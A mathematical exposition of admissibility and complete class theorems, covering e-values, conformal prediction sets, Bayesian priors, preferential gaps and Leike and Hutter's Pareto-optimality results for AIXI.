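An ordinary test requires the statistician to fix the loss in advance, as well as the sample size. Suppose a false rejection costs 20 and she wants her expected loss to be at most 1 if the null is true. Rejecting when the p-value is at most 0.05 achieves this. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, considers what happens if there are more drastic options. If a vaccine does not work, vaccinating everyone over 60 costs 20, everyone over 40 costs 100, and the whole population costs 500. A natural rule is to take the most drastic action whose cost times the p-value is at most 1. Its expected loss under the null is

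0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

and with more actions it can grow without limit. The same happens if officials see the p-value first and then propose a single action. Grünwald puts the expected loss in one such example at 3. By his own rule it should be 2, because the rule rejects the action costing 100 when the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.02, but that is still twice the limit.

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic S whose expected value is at most 1 under every null distribution. The value of an e-process at a stopping time is one example. If the decision maker always takes the most drastic action whose loss under the null is at most S, her expected loss under the null is at most 1. This bound holds no matter who chooses the available actions, even if they have seen the data.

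Grünwald describes his main theorem as in the spirit of a complete class theorem. A rule is safe if its expected loss under the null is at most 1 even when an adversary who sees the data chooses the menu of actions. One safe rule dominates another if it never takes a less drastic action and sometimes takes a more drastic one, since drastic actions are better if the null is false. Given a safe rule, let S be the largest loss it could incur under the null for the observed data, over all possible menus. Because the rule is safe, S has expected value at most 1 under the null, so S is an e-value. The rule that takes the most drastic action whose loss under the null is at most S is also safe, and it is at least as drastic as the original. So if every menu is finite, the rules based on e-values form a complete class, and every admissible rule is one of them.

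The converse requires three conditions: the null distributions agree on which events have probability zero, S has an expected value of exactly 1 under at least one of them, and every value S can take equals the loss of some available action. Without the last condition, the chosen action's loss can be less than S allows. If S is 50 and the possible losses are 20, 100 and 500, the decision maker takes an action with a loss of 20, and another rule might use the remaining 30 on other data.

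This notion of dominance has the same weakness as the one for e-processes, because an e-value that is large when the data favour the null over the alternative can still give an admissible rule. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, object that dominance with probability one is too demanding and does not recover the uniformly most powerful tests of classical theory. They compare expected losses under the alternative instead. If the adversary may still choose the loss based on the data, nearly every e-value with expected value exactly 1 remains admissible. If the comparison uses only losses that do not depend on the data, an e-value must also increase with the likelihood ratio to be admissible, which excludes those that are large when the data favour the null. With a single loss, their theorem reduces to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which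 the likelihood ratio test is the most powerful test at its level.

*Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits Koning with proving that every p-value that remains valid when the significance level is chosen after seeing the data is the reciprocal of an e-value. *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (2026) considers tests of many hypotheses at once that limit the expected share of rejections that are false. In this setting, the admissible procedures based on weighted means of e-values form a complete class.

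### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a set of values that should contain the next response with at least a given probability, such as 90%. This requirement, called coverage, cannot define admissibility alone, because the set of all possible responses always meets it. Polson and Zantedeschi therefore treat coverage as a constraint and compare the expected lengths of the sets that satisfy it.

Conformal prediction is a standard way to construct such sets. It uses a score for how badly a response fits. If the order of 99 earlier cases and a new one is irrelevant, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set of responses that score no higher than the 90th smallest earlier score therefore has 90% coverage. A cutoff at the 89th score gives too little coverage, and one at the 91st can only make the set longer, so the 90th is admissible among cutoffs at a fixed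 rank.

This does not cover sets based on other scores. In one of Polson and Zantedeschi's simulations, the response y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 + x, where x is uniform between 0 and 1. Using |y| as the score gives the interval ±2.51 for every x. The score |y|/(1 + x) would give ±1.645(1 + x), which has the same coverage and an average half-width of 2.47. The fixed interval covers about 99% of responses when x is near 0 but only 79% when x is near 1, because the 90% guarantee is an average over x.

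### Does one criterion imply another?

Polson and Zantedeschi define a predictive system as a combination of four components, each with its own criterion. The fourth component is an online strategy, whose average loss must approach the lowest expected loss possible for someone who knew θ. They prove that none of the four criteria implies another. For any two of them, some system satisfies one and fails the other. Their proof combines examples like these, for tosses of a coin under log loss:

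| Component | An example that satisfies its criterion | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Bayes forecast for a full-support prior | S/n |
| e-process | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio with a constant percentage fee |
| Prediction set | Conformal set at the lowest sufficient rank | The same set at a higher rank |
| Online strategy | Jeffreys forecasts | Always forecasting 0 |

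The proof separates two criteria by taking a good example from one row and a bad one from the other. The same proof would work for almost any criteria that apply to different components, and Polson and Zantedeschi concede that the result "may appear definitional". They answer that all their examples concern the same coin and that no system fails merely because it lacks a component. Both points are true, but the components can still be combined freely. One can just as easily choose four good examples, so the theorem does not show that the criteria conflict.

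A guarantee for one component of a system does not necessarily carry over to another. Polson and Zantedeschi have in mind systems such as an AI model trained under a proper score, with a sequential safety monitor and a conformal layer around its outputs. A conformal set built on the plug-in forecaster keeps its 90% coverage even though the forecasts have infinite risk under log loss, so the validity of the sets is no reason to trust the forecasts.

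Admissibility does not imply that a forecaster's average loss approaches the minimum in the long run, nor does the reverse hold. The constant forecast 0.3 is admissible, but its average loss never approaches the minimum if θ is 0.7. A forecaster who uses the Jeffreys rule but ignores the first toss does reach the minimum in the long run, yet her forecasts are inadmissible from the second toss on because they depend on the order of the tosses.

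Sequential tests give another example. Suppose θ is either 0.5 or 0.7, the statistician will see all 200 tosses, and a wrong conclusion has a loss of 1. If she rejects 0.5 whenever the likelihood ratio has ever reached 20, she rejects some sequences whose final ratio is low and accepts others whose final ratio is higher. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based only on the final ratio can have the same rate of false rejections and more power, so it dominates hers. Her test is inadmissible, even though she built it from an admissible e-process, because it also limits false rejections under early stopping and she never stops early.

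## What the complete class theorems do and do not justify

Many people use the complete class theorems to argue for Bayesian methods. They reason that nobody should use a dominated rule when the rule that dominates it is available. Under the conditions of the theorems, every undominated rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. So anyone who rejects dominated rules must act as if she had a prior, even if she thinks priors have no place in statistics.

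### Why the argument appeals

Rougier addresses the argument to statisticians who avoid priors. He writes that a Bayes rule for a positive prior is always admissible, so choosing such a prior is a simple way to avoid dominated rules. If these statisticians cannot find a positive prior for which their rule is a Bayes rule, they cannot show that the rule is admissible.

The premise is, as the textbook chapter *Admissibility* puts it, "a very weak requirement". The chapter compares someone who swaps a rule for one with higher risk everywhere to Bruno de Finetti's "sure loser", a person whose bets guarantee a loss.

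In *Complete Class* (abramdemski 2018), Abram Demski prefers this argument to the Dutch book arguments, which show that someone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He objects that these bets are hypothetical and that being willing to bet is not the same as believing. Using a dominated rule, however, is a mistake in a decision the person actually faces, and whoever points it out helps her instead of taking her money. Demski also sketches a version that assumes no probabilities, so that it might persuade someone who doubts she needs them.

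### Common overstatements

Many statements of the theorems leave out a condition.

| Claim | Counterexample | Conditions that make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Every Bayes rule is admissible | Saying "A" even after heads, when certain that the coin is the two-tailed coin A | All Bayes rules for the prior have the same risk function; or the prior has full support, the Bayes risk is finite and all risk functions are continuous |
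| Every admissible rule is Bayes | The sample mean of normal data in one dimension | Compact parameter space, finite and continuous risks, mixtures allowed |
| Every admissible rule is Bayes for a full-support prior | The constant forecast 0.3 under squared error | Finitely many states, actions and possible data, mixtures allowed |

The claim that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior combines the first two rows. The claim is false if the prior can have zeros, because a Bayes rule for such a prior can be inadmissible. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) states this version for finite problems, and so does Demski. His post originally required the prior to have full support, but he removed the requirement after a commenter, jessicata, pointed out that always forecasting 0 for a coin is admissible under squared error but is not Bayes for any full-support prior. Her example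 allows infinitely many forecasts, whereas Demski's theorem is about finitely many actions. He suspected that his original statement might still be true for finitely many actions, and the linear programming proof shows that it is.

Rougier assumes that his equivalence between admissible rules and Bayes rules also extends to infinitely many states, where he says it "holds for practical purposes". But the plug-in estimate S/n for a coin is admissible under squared error and is not the posterior mean for any full-support prior. A statistician can therefore prove a rule admissible without finding a positive prior for it.

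*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the complete class theorem, in which every decision rule is either Bayesian or dominated by a Bayesian rule. The sample mean of normal data in one dimension is a counterexample, since it is neither.

With infinitely many states, a Bayes rule can be inadmissible even if the prior has full support. For example, if every rule has infinite average risk under the prior, then every rule minimises the average and is therefore Bayes, including any inadmissible ones.

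### The prior may be nobody's belief

Even when the theorems apply, they derive the prior from the rule, and the statistician may have chosen the rule for other reasons. Suppose she estimates a coin's probability of heads from n tosses under squared error and wants the lowest possible worst-case risk. The estimate (S + a)/(n + 2a) has risk

[nθ(1 − θ) + a²(1 − 2θ)²]/(n + 2a)².

If a = √n/2, the numerator is n/4 for every θ, so the risk is constant. The estimate is also the Bayes rule for a Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior. No rule can have a lower worst-case risk, since it would then have a lower average risk under this prior.

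For four tosses the prior is uniform and gives θ a 40% probability of being between 0.3 and 0.7. For 100 tosses it is Beta(5, 5), and the probability is 80%. But she learns nothing about the coin from the number of tosses she plans to make, so these priors cannot both be her beliefs. They are a by-product of her aim to limit her worst-case risk.

Commenting on Demski's post, jessicata called the weights such theorems produce "a rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure", and Demski basically agreed.

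A Bayesian can reply that the implied prior is still a useful check on a rule. For the coin whose probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.7, someone who always guesses 0.3 acts as if 0.3 had a probability of at least 0.7. If she does not believe that, she has a reason to change her rule. However, this reply assumes that the implied prior should match her beliefs, and the theorems do not establish that.

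A prior need not be reasonable. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012) argue in *Rationality of belief* that having a prior does not distinguish rational beliefs from irrational ones. They add that the Bayesian approach cannot describe how people form their priors when it is applied to a state space that covers every source of uncertainty.

### The trade-off between prior and loss

The same behaviour can also result from different priors if the losses differ. Let g(θ) be any positive function, and multiply the loss in each state by g(θ). As in the proof that the plug-in rule is admissible, this does not change which rules dominate which. But

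Σ π(θ) R(θ, δ) = Σ [π(θ)/g(θ)] [g(θ) R(θ, δ)],

so a Bayes rule for the prior π and the old loss is a Bayes rule for the new loss and a prior proportional to π/g.

For example, one person assigns probability 0.8 to the state 0.3 and loses 1 for any wrong guess. Another thinks the states equally likely but loses 4 for a wrong guess if θ is 0.3 and 1 if it is 0.7. For both, a mistake in the state 0.3 counts four times as much as a mistake in the state 0.7. They will make the same guesses however many tosses they see, so an observer cannot tell from their guesses who holds which belief.

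The theorems take the loss as given, but stating the loss in dollars does not settle how much a dollar matters in each state. A dollar may matter more to a homeowner if her house has flooded. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* makes the same point about theories that derive probabilities and utilities together from a person's preferences. In these theories, the prior is unique only if one assumes that the utility of a consequence does not depend on the state. The axioms do not imply this assumption, and without it infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

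Demski replaces the states with people to show how little the proof establishes about belief. The risk in a state becomes the loss to a person, and a dominating rule becomes one that harms nobody and helps somebody. The same hyperplane argument then gives each person a weight, much as in John Harsanyi's theorem on utilitarianism. These weights measure how much each person counts in the collective decision, and nobody would interpret them as probabilities.

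### What the argument takes for granted

Polson and Zantedeschi use "no shame" to mean admissible. They follow the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished guilt, which comes from breaking an external rule, from shame, which comes from falling short of one's own standard. They write that a dominated rule is condemned "only by the loss function the analyst declared". Someone who has a different loss, or who objects to judging a rule by its average loss, need not accept this criticism.

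Admissibility also depends on the model. A forecaster who uses a uniform prior for a coin's probability of heads has an admissible strategy under total log loss. If the outcomes in fact alternate between heads and tails, her forecasts stay close to 1/2 and she loses about 0.693 per toss forever, although the pattern is obvious. Adding alternating sequences to the parameter space does not make her strategy inadmissible, because it is the only Bayes strategy for her prior and any other strategy has a higher average risk over the original states.

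The theorems also apply to one decision problem at a time. Rougier argues that admissible rules obey the likelihood principle, which requires the same inference from two experiments whenever their likelihoods are proportional. He reasons that admissible rules are Bayes and that Bayes rules obey the principle. But his proof uses the same prior in both experiments, and rules that are admissible in each experiment may be Bayes under different priors.

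Suppose a statistician estimates θ, a coin's probability of heads, by its posterior mean. She uses a uniform prior if she plans to toss the coin four times, and a Beta(2, 2) prior if she plans to toss until the first head. Three tails followed by a head have probability θ(1 − θ)³ in both experiments, but her estimate is 1/3 in the first and 3/8 in the second. Both rules are admissible, but using them together violates the likelihood principle, which requires the same estimate in both experiments.

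A stronger argument for the principle comes from judging the two rules together. Suppose a fair draw decides which experiment she runs, and θ has finitely many possible values, all strictly between 0 and 1. Her plan for both experiments is now a single rule, and if that rule is admissible, all its estimates must come from one prior. A rule that gives different estimates for proportional likelihoods is therefore inadmissible.

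### When a dominated rule is the better choice

With ten unknown normal means, the James–Stein rule is inadmissible, but its expected total squared error never exceeds 10. Always estimating zero is admissible, and its total squared error is 90 if every mean is 3. A statistician choosing between only these two rules has good reason to choose the inadmissible one unless she knows that the means are near zero.

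Rougier warns that an admissible rule need not dominate a given inadmissible one. A statistician may know that her rule is inadmissible without knowing which rule dominates it, and Rougier concedes that she is then not wrong to keep using it. He also assumes that the rules being compared take about equal effort to compute. The premise that nobody should use a dominated rule is therefore convincing only when the better rule is known and practical.

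Bayesians can answer that always estimating zero corresponds to certainty that every mean is zero, and that they would choose a more sensible prior. Van Rooyen treats choosing an admissible algorithm as equivalent to choosing a prior. Demski accepts that the theorem supports only "some" prior and says that further considerations favour widely spread ones. These considerations rule out the constant estimate, which is admissible.

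### Preferences with gaps

Thornley criticises the use of such theorems to predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. He rejects the claim that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. He argues that the complete class theorem does not imply this claim because it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Expressing loss as a number assumes completeness, because any two numbers can be compared.

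Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. She may have no preference between them, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. He calls her attitude a preferential gap.

Such gaps could make her exploitable if she ignored the options she had already turned down. Suppose she can take the egg with the dollar, or turn it down and then choose between the egg alone and the album. Since she has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, she might turn down the egg with the dollar and end up with the egg alone. She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down, so after refusing the egg with the dollar, she would take the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects her from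 every such trap and, if she can foresee the choices ahead and her strict preferences are transitive, never makes her act against a preference.

One commenter objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, arguing that Arrow's impossibility theorem is still a theorem about voting even if people question its assumptions. The commenter also found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system without it. Thornley replied that a broader definition would not make the claim about dominated strategies true.

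The hyperplane argument still applies to some incomplete preferences. Suppose a person cares about two kinds of loss, such as heirlooms and money, and has no exchange rate between them. With k states, each rule has 2k expected losses. If mixtures are allowed and no available rule is at least as good as hers on all of these losses and better on one, the finite theorem gives nonnegative weights under which her rule minimises the weighted sum. An observer could therefore describe her choice as maximising expected utility. But the implied exchange rate may vary between states and between decisions, so avoiding dominated rules does not require her to have a fixed one.

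### When every rule is admissible

Demski's version without probabilities removes the likelihoods by making observation errors part of the state. For example, a temperature of zero with a thermometer reading of one is a different state from a temperature of zero with a reading of zero. He says this does not limit what the theorem can express. However, it makes the theorem rule out much less.

The problem with one toss of a coin now has four states, one for each combination of coin and outcome. After either outcome, each guess is wrong for exactly one of the two coins. Every rule's losses therefore add up to 2 over the four states, so no rule dominates another. Even the rule that guesses 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails is admissible. It is a Bayes rule for someone who believes that the coin labelled 0.3 usually lands heads, a belief that the likelihoods had excluded.

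The same happens in forecasting if the parameter space contains every possible sequence of outcomes. Take any two strategies for forecasting N tosses that differ somewhere. Follow a sequence to the first point where they differ. From there on, let each toss land heads if the first strategy gives heads a higher probability than the second does, and tails if it gives heads a lower probability. Where they agree, choose an outcome to which both give at least 1/2. The first strategy has the lower total loss on this sequence, under both squared error and log loss. Since this works for any two strategies, all of them are admissible.

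In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a similar theorem for agents whose actions affect what happens next. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment. An environment corresponds to a state, a policy to a decision rule, and Pareto optimality to admissibility. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter had already proved that Bayesian policies of this kind are Pareto optimal, and he regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for an optimal agent.

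The later theorem is that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments. The proof is short.

1. Suppose a policy τ dominates a policy π. The two must differ, so there is some history that both could produce and after which they choose different actions for the first time.

2. Construct an environment that replays the observations and rewards of that history. If the next action is the one π would choose, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise it gives 0 at every later step.

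3. Both policies earn the same up to the point where they separate. After that, π earns the maximum and τ earns nothing, so τ does not dominate π.

For example, if a reward at step t counts for 2⁻ᵗ and the policies first differ at the third step, π earns 1/4 more. The constructed environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter note that the environment has finitely many internal states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version for environments whose probabilities are computable.

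Requiring a full-support prior hardly helps. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π and gives no reward after the first deviation. An agent that follows π never gets evidence against this threat, since its observations are equally likely whether or not the threat is real. It will deviate only if it expects almost no further reward from following π. By making the remaining weight small enough, they bring AIXI's expected reward as close as they like to that of π in every environment. So π, which may be to do nothing, is nearly optimal under a prior that gives every computable environment positive weight.

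In ordinary forecasting, a poor full-support prior does less harm because the forecasts do not affect the outcomes, so the forecaster sees the same evidence whatever it predicts. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI also succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only its next reward.

Leike and Hutter consider a different criterion, which requires the gap between a policy's expected future reward and the best achievable to vanish on average over time. A policy called BayesExp satisfies it for any universal prior by exploring more. But BayesExp must take actions that it expects to lose a lot of reward, and a policy can also meet the criterion by entering a trap where it can no longer do any better. They leave open what a good criterion would be.

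Under a long-run criterion, a rich parameter space can have the opposite effect and leave no rule admissible. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) and *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) evaluate forecasters by their average loss per round in the limit. Suppose a predictor ρ has positive long-run excess loss (average loss beyond the unavoidable part) when the true law is μ. Averaging the probabilities that ρ and μ give to each sequence produces a new predictor. Under log loss, its total loss exceeds that of ρ by at most log 2 under any law, so its long-run average loss is no greater. Its long-run excess loss under μ is zero, so it dominates ρ. Therefore, no predictor is admissible unless one has zero long-run excess loss under every law in the class. The Bayes rules still form an essentially complete class, even if each prior is restricted to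 countably many laws.
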